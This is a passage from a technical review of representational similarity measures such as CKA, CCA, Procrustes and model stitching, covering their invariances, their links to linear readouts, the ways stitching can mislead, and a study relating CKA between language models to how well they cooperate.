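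One test moved 2% of the points in a layer, each in a random direction, using artificial data and activations from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. As the points moved further away, CKA fell almost to zero, while TSI stayed high. TSI has a guaranteed minimum here because about 0.98³, or 94%, of the triplets contain no moved points.

The neighbour-based measures they tested also fell almost to zero, which is surprising for methods that look only at local structure. Soares and colleagues attribute this to finding neighbours by inner product. A point with a very large norm can have a large inner product with many others, so it counts as their neighbour even though it is far away. A neighbour-based measure therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless it accounts for distance when finding neighbours.

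TSI's guarantee is useful only when few points move. If half of them move, only about an eighth of the triplets are unaffected, so the guaranteed minimum is about 0.125, well below the score for unrelated layers. TSI also changes little when two networks represent 2% of the inputs very differently, which might be the difference a researcher wants to find.

*Contravariance Theory* proposes a different repair: removing unequal scaling, duplicated neurons and redundant features before computing CKA. It proves that exactly aligned networks then have a perfect "canonical" CKA, even if their ordinary CKA is low. It also shows that a high linear CKA implies high similarity under a scaled version of Procrustes, so a high score is easier to interpret than a low one. Applying the repair to a real network would require deciding which features are redundant, and that depends on the task.

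Any measure that ignores large movements will miss some real differences. Soares and colleagues give an example with three tight, widely separated clusters. Moving the third cluster from near the first to near the second changes the layer's overall arrangement, but each point keeps the same nearest neighbours within its cluster, so neighbour-based measures still give a perfect score of 1. Sensitivity to such a move is useful to a researcher who wants to know how a network arranges its classes.

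## What similarity implies about function

A high CKA or CCA score between layers of two networks implies that simple linear readouts from those layers agree on average over a wide range of tasks. The readouts may still disagree on any particular task, so a high score doesn't show that the networks do the same thing. Model stitching tests function more directly by running the later layers of one network on the activations of another, but it can also mislead.

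### Scores as average agreement between readouts

The link between scores and readouts comes from Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Suppose a researcher wants to predict a target z, with one number for each of n inputs, from a centred layer X. The readout is Xw, where w holds one weight per neuron. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

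zᵀXw/n − ½(a‖Xw‖²/n + b‖w‖²)

The first term measures agreement with the target. The constant a sets the penalty for large outputs, and b sets the penalty for large weights. With a = 1 and b = 0, the result is ordinary linear regression. With a = 0, each neuron's weight is its covariance with the target divided by b, regardless of the other neurons' activity. One step of gradient descent from zero weights gives the same readout, up to scale.

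To compare X with a second layer Y, fit a readout from each to the same target and take the inner product of the two readouts. With a = 0, they are Kz/(nb) and Lz/(nb), where K and L are the Gram matrices, so the inner product is proportional to zᵀKLz. Now average over many targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. The terms that pair different inputs average to zero, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of KL. This is the same as multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding everything up, which gives the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the typical sizes of the readouts gives CKA itself:

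CKA = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √(E‖Xw‖² × E‖Yv‖²)

Here v holds the weights for Y, and E is the average over targets. With a = 1 and b = 0, the same formula gives the mean squared canonical correlation if the layers have equal widths. Intermediate values of a and b correspond to the regularised CCA described earlier.

The dispute over invariance can therefore be restated as whether a readout is penalized for large weights. CCA is appropriate if there is no penalty, whereas CKA is appropriate if the penalty makes it hard for the readout to amplify a low-variance direction.

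### Why the average can hide disagreement

The result depends on an unusual set of tasks. A typical target in the average assigns each photograph an independent random value, so two nearly identical photographs are as likely to get opposite values as similar ones. In real tasks, similar inputs usually have similar answers. Harvey and colleagues show how to replace the random targets with a chosen distribution of tasks, but the score is then no longer standard CKA.

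Toy pair B has a CKA of 0.999. If the target is the shared animal–vehicle pattern, the two layers' readouts are identical. If the target is one of the nine small patterns in X, the readout from X reproduces it and the readout from Y is zero. The small patterns hardly affect the average because their readouts are much weaker.

Pair A shows the reverse. Its CKA is only 0.02, yet the two layers' readouts correlate perfectly when the target is animal against vehicle or day against night, differing only in strength, by a factor of 100. For a target that mixes the two patterns equally, the readouts' correlation is 0.02. Two layers can therefore have a low CKA score and still agree on the tasks a researcher cares about.

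Readouts from similar layers can have opposite signs. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, with variance 1, and the neurons correlate at 0.9, so CKA is 0.81. If the target is the first neuron's activation minus the second's, the first neuron gets a positive weight and the second a negative one, and the readouts correlate at −0.9. But each readout explains only 5% of the target's variance, so neither layer supports this task well. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all targets of a fixed size, and researchers could report these alongside the average.

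"What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information" proves that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, if both use the same normalisation. A small average difference between readouts guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions, so Procrustes is the stricter measure.

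### How model stitching works

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. Two studies from 2021 developed it as an alternative to similarity scores: Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. The procedure is as follows:

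1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to a chosen point and the receiver's layers after the corresponding point.
3. Join them with a small trainable layer. In convolutional networks, this layer usually applies the same linear map from the sender's channels to the receiver's channels at every position in the image.
4. Train only the joining layer.
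5. Measure the stitched network's accuracy on new images and compare it with the receiver's own accuracy. The loss in accuracy is the stitching penalty.

The joining layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so the joining layer couldn't make up for missing features.

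When the sender and receiver differed only in their random seeds, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. ImageNet networks trained without labels also worked as senders for a network trained with labels, with accuracy falling by up to 5 points. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

Stitching can also show that one representation is more useful than another, which a symmetric score can't. Stitching the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved the second network's accuracy. The stitching penalty is easier to interpret than a CKA score because it is measured in accuracy.

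### Matching activations or solving the task

There are two common ways to fit the joining layer. Direct matching uses least squares to bring the sender's transformed activations as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same images. Task training adjusts the joining layer to reduce the stitched network's errors.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on three convolutional architectures. Task training came close to the receiver's accuracy at nearly every layer of a ResNet-20. Its worst result, just after the first convolution, was 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching often worked fairly well but failed badly at several layers.

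Training the joining layer on the task, starting from the least-squares fit, improved the stitched network's performance but lowered the CKA between the transformed activations and the receiver's own. Task training also did better than least squares when the joining layer was limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The directions with the most variance were therefore not always the ones the receiver's performance depended on, which is a problem for both SVCCA and CKA.

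CKA and stitching disagreed in several other experiments.

| Comparison | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained with and without labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.35–0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of at most 3 points |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter and twice the standard width | 0.7–0.9 | Wide sender improves the narrow receiver, but not the reverse |
| ResNet stitched to itself, with training that also lowers CKA | Below 0.7 | Accuracy essentially unchanged |

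The first two rows come from Bansal and colleagues, and the third comes from Csiszárik and colleagues, who found an average CKA of 0.92 for ordinary stitched ResNets. The third row resembles the experiment that trained networks to produce heatmaps that look like pictures.

Some disagreement between CKA and stitching is inevitable, because a linear joining layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of the channels, whereas CKA is meant to detect most such transformations. When stitching succeeds despite low CKA, the two networks may just have the same features at different scales.

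The link is stronger in the other direction, from alignment to stitching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can provide an upper bound on the error after stitching. High alignment is therefore informative, but low alignment doesn't imply that stitching will fail.

### Success for the wrong reasons

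Successful stitching doesn't prove that two layers are alike, because the joining layer may learn to produce some other input that makes the receiving network give the right answers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suspected this in *Model Stitching* after stitching late layers of small ResNets into much earlier layers of other networks and getting high accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this suspicion on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test and checked how often a layer scored as most similar to itself under each method.

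| Method | Same layer, same network: ResNet / transformer (%) | Corresponding layer, other network: ResNet / transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 100 / 100 | 12.5 / 8.3 |
| Procrustes | 100 / 100 | 19.2 / 18.3 |
| Linear CKA | 100 / 100 | 96.1 / 34.8 |
| Stitching, task training | 63.8 / 24.2 | 35.3 / 10.0 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100 / 100 | 66.4 / 11.9 |

Task-trained stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The percentages may exaggerate the problem, since many stitched networks had nearly the same accuracy and small differences could decide the ranking. But Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a receiver normally gets. The detectors could usually separate the task-trained activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was accurate. Direct matching gave high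 accuracy only when its activations looked normal.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that had no relevant information in common. One receiver recognised greyscale handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and the sender had learned to classify plain patches of colour. With a joining layer trained to map each colour to a digit class, the stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer tested.

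A sender trained on ImageNet photographs also worked with a receiver trained to recognise birdsong from spectrograms. The pair sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy when stitched just before the final classifier, while the receiver's accuracy on birdsong was 78%. Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender with clusters of random noise, one per class. An ImageNet receiver classified the noise with less than 5% accuracy when they inserted it before the first or second block, 97% before the third, and 100% from the fourth on.

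This is probably because the joining layer only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to the right class, regardless of what the cluster represents. An untrained sender fails because it doesn't separate the classes, so Bansal and colleagues' check couldn't have revealed this problem.

In these examples, Smith and colleagues departed from normal practice by training the joining layer on a task the receiver had never learned. They also ran a more conventional test with coloured digits, where colour and shape each identified the class. A sender that relied on colour worked when joined to a receiver that relied on shape. But the sender might still have passed on some information about shape, so the more extreme tests were needed.

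The same objection applies to CKA if the images are badly chosen. Suppose one network groups the coloured digits tightly by colour and another groups them tightly by shape, with equal distances between groups. If each digit always has its own colour, the groups are identical and CKA is 1, but if every colour appears equally often with every digit, CKA is 0. Researchers can therefore learn more from images in which the cues conflict.

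*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a stricter definition of similarity, under which two representations are similar only if they contain exactly the same information about the input. The colour and digit networks would fail this test, but so could two networks that solve a task the same way and differ in some irrelevant detail.

Failed stitching is hard to interpret too. Balogh and Jelasity consider it good evidence that two layers are functionally different, while Smith and colleagues point out that training may have failed to find a suitable joining layer. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck when it started from random weights, so failure is stronger evidence of a functional difference if it recurs from several starting points.

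### Training on inputs the sender can't distinguish

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter version of stitching. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the chosen layer nearly match those for the real image. They train the joining layer on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and test the stitched network on real images.

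If the sender relies only on colour, a synthetic image has to match the original's colours but not its shape. A receiver that relies on shape will respond quite differently to the two images, so the joining layer learns the wrong mapping and fails on real images. If both networks ignore the same changes to an image, the receiver's response stays the same and stitching works. The target has to come from the receiver because the original labels wouldn't show the difference.

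Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, including a sender whose training images contained coloured pixels that indicated the class. Under ordinary stitching, this sender appeared highly similar to a normal network in the deep layers. With the new method, agreement with the receiver's predictions fell to chance. The new method also revealed differences, mostly undetected by ordinary stitching, between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors).

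But the new method may be too strict. The synthetic images can look nothing like photographs, and two networks that respond differently to them may still behave alike on every image they would meet in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for functional similarity, so we can't tell which version is most faithful. They tested only image classifiers.

### The same readouts from different neurons

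Two layers can also support the same readouts with differently organised neurons. For example, no neuron in the four-image layer X responds positively only to the cat, but the 45° rotation from the first section produces one that does. CKA between X and its rotated version is exactly 1.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a similar change through training. They distinguish decoding (what a readout can extract from the whole population) from encoding (how that information is distributed across individual neurons). To study encoding, they represent each neuron as a point and place neurons that respond to similar inputs close together. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a term to the training objective that pulled neurons into groups, each specialising in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

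| Measured against ordinary networks | Ordinary training | With specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

This evidence is causal because an added training term changed how the neurons were organised, with 20 networks per condition, and CKA didn't change. The networks with specialised neurons were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% instead of 32%). The training term caused that difference too, but not necessarily by grouping the neurons.

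CKA ignores rotations by design, so a high CKA score is not evidence that two networks share the same circuits, the groups of neurons and connections that carry out a computation. To transfer an explanation of particular neurons from one network to another, researchers need to compare the neurons themselves.

### CKA and the behaviour of language models together

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tried to link CKA to how language models behave when they interact. They tested all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, including each model paired with itself. For each pair, they computed linear CKA on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and averaged it over all combinations of layers.

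The pairs played four games that involve cooperation or coordination. The table shows the estimated improvement as CKA rises from 0 to 1.

| Game | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing a partner's secret word from a one-word hint | 88.2 |
| Contributing to a shared pot that grows by 30% each round | 34.8 |
| Dividing a dollar, with no payment if the demands exceed it | 29.9 |
| Choosing a number close to two-thirds of the pair's average | 4.5 |

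Actual scores ranged only from 0.106 to 0.92. Over that range, correct guesses in the word game rose by about 66%. The pairs also brainstormed for four creative tasks, such as writing a haiku. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses, but their quality showed no consistent trend.

This link is correlational, because Potter and colleagues compared existing models and didn't change any model's representations to see whether its behaviour changed. They did use a regression that allowed for each model's general tendencies. In further analyses, they controlled for differences in size and general ability, and for whether the models were identical, came from the same family or shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces). CKA remained a significant predictor except in the number game, where its effect was no longer significant once they controlled for how far apart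 the models' choices were.

Overlapping training data could still explain both the similar representations and the better cooperation. Potter and colleagues accept that CKA may be a proxy for such unmeasured factors. Their average is also an odd measure of similarity because it includes comparisons between early and late layers, so the language model phi-4 scored only 0.92 against itself. The trends held when they matched each layer with its most similar counterpart and when they used debiased CKA, so the averaging alone doesn't explain them.

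CKA may be useful for choosing which models to combine, since a correlation between similarity and how well models work together is enough for prediction. There is no evidence yet that making two models' representations more similar would make them work better together.

### What each measure shows

The table assumes enough inputs to rule out high scores by chance. Every entry applies only to the kind of inputs the researcher used.

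| Measure | What it ignores | What it weights most | What a high score shows | What a high score doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation | All directions equally | A linear readout can recover the narrower layer's patterns from the wider layer | That the layers arrange inputs alike, or that either network uses these patterns |
| SVCCA | Directions below the variance threshold | All remaining directions equally | The layers' main directions overlap | That the discarded directions match or don't matter |
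| PWCCA | Invertible linear transformations of the second layer | Directions with large activations in the first layer | Much of the first layer's activity has a match in the second | That the reverse is true |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and overall scale | Directions with high variance in both layers, and inputs with very large activations | The layers share a dominant arrangement of the inputs | That smaller directions match, that most inputs contribute, or that the neurons have similar roles |
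| Procrustes, scaled | Rotations, reflections and overall scale | High-variance directions, but less heavily than CKA | The layers have similar overall shapes, so readouts agree on average | That the networks rely on the same cues or behave alike on other inputs |
| Neighbour overlap | Everything except which inputs are closest | Each input's nearest neighbours | The layers agree on which inputs are most alike | That distant groups of inputs have the same arrangement |
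| Stitching, task training | Whatever the joining layer can undo or the receiver doesn't need | Whatever reduces errors on the chosen task | The receiver can do the task with the sender's activations after a simple transformation | That the two networks use the same information |
| Invariance-aware stitching | Differences that don't affect the receiver's response | The receiver's response to inputs the sender can't distinguish | The networks also tend to ignore the same changes to an input | That their neurons or circuits match |
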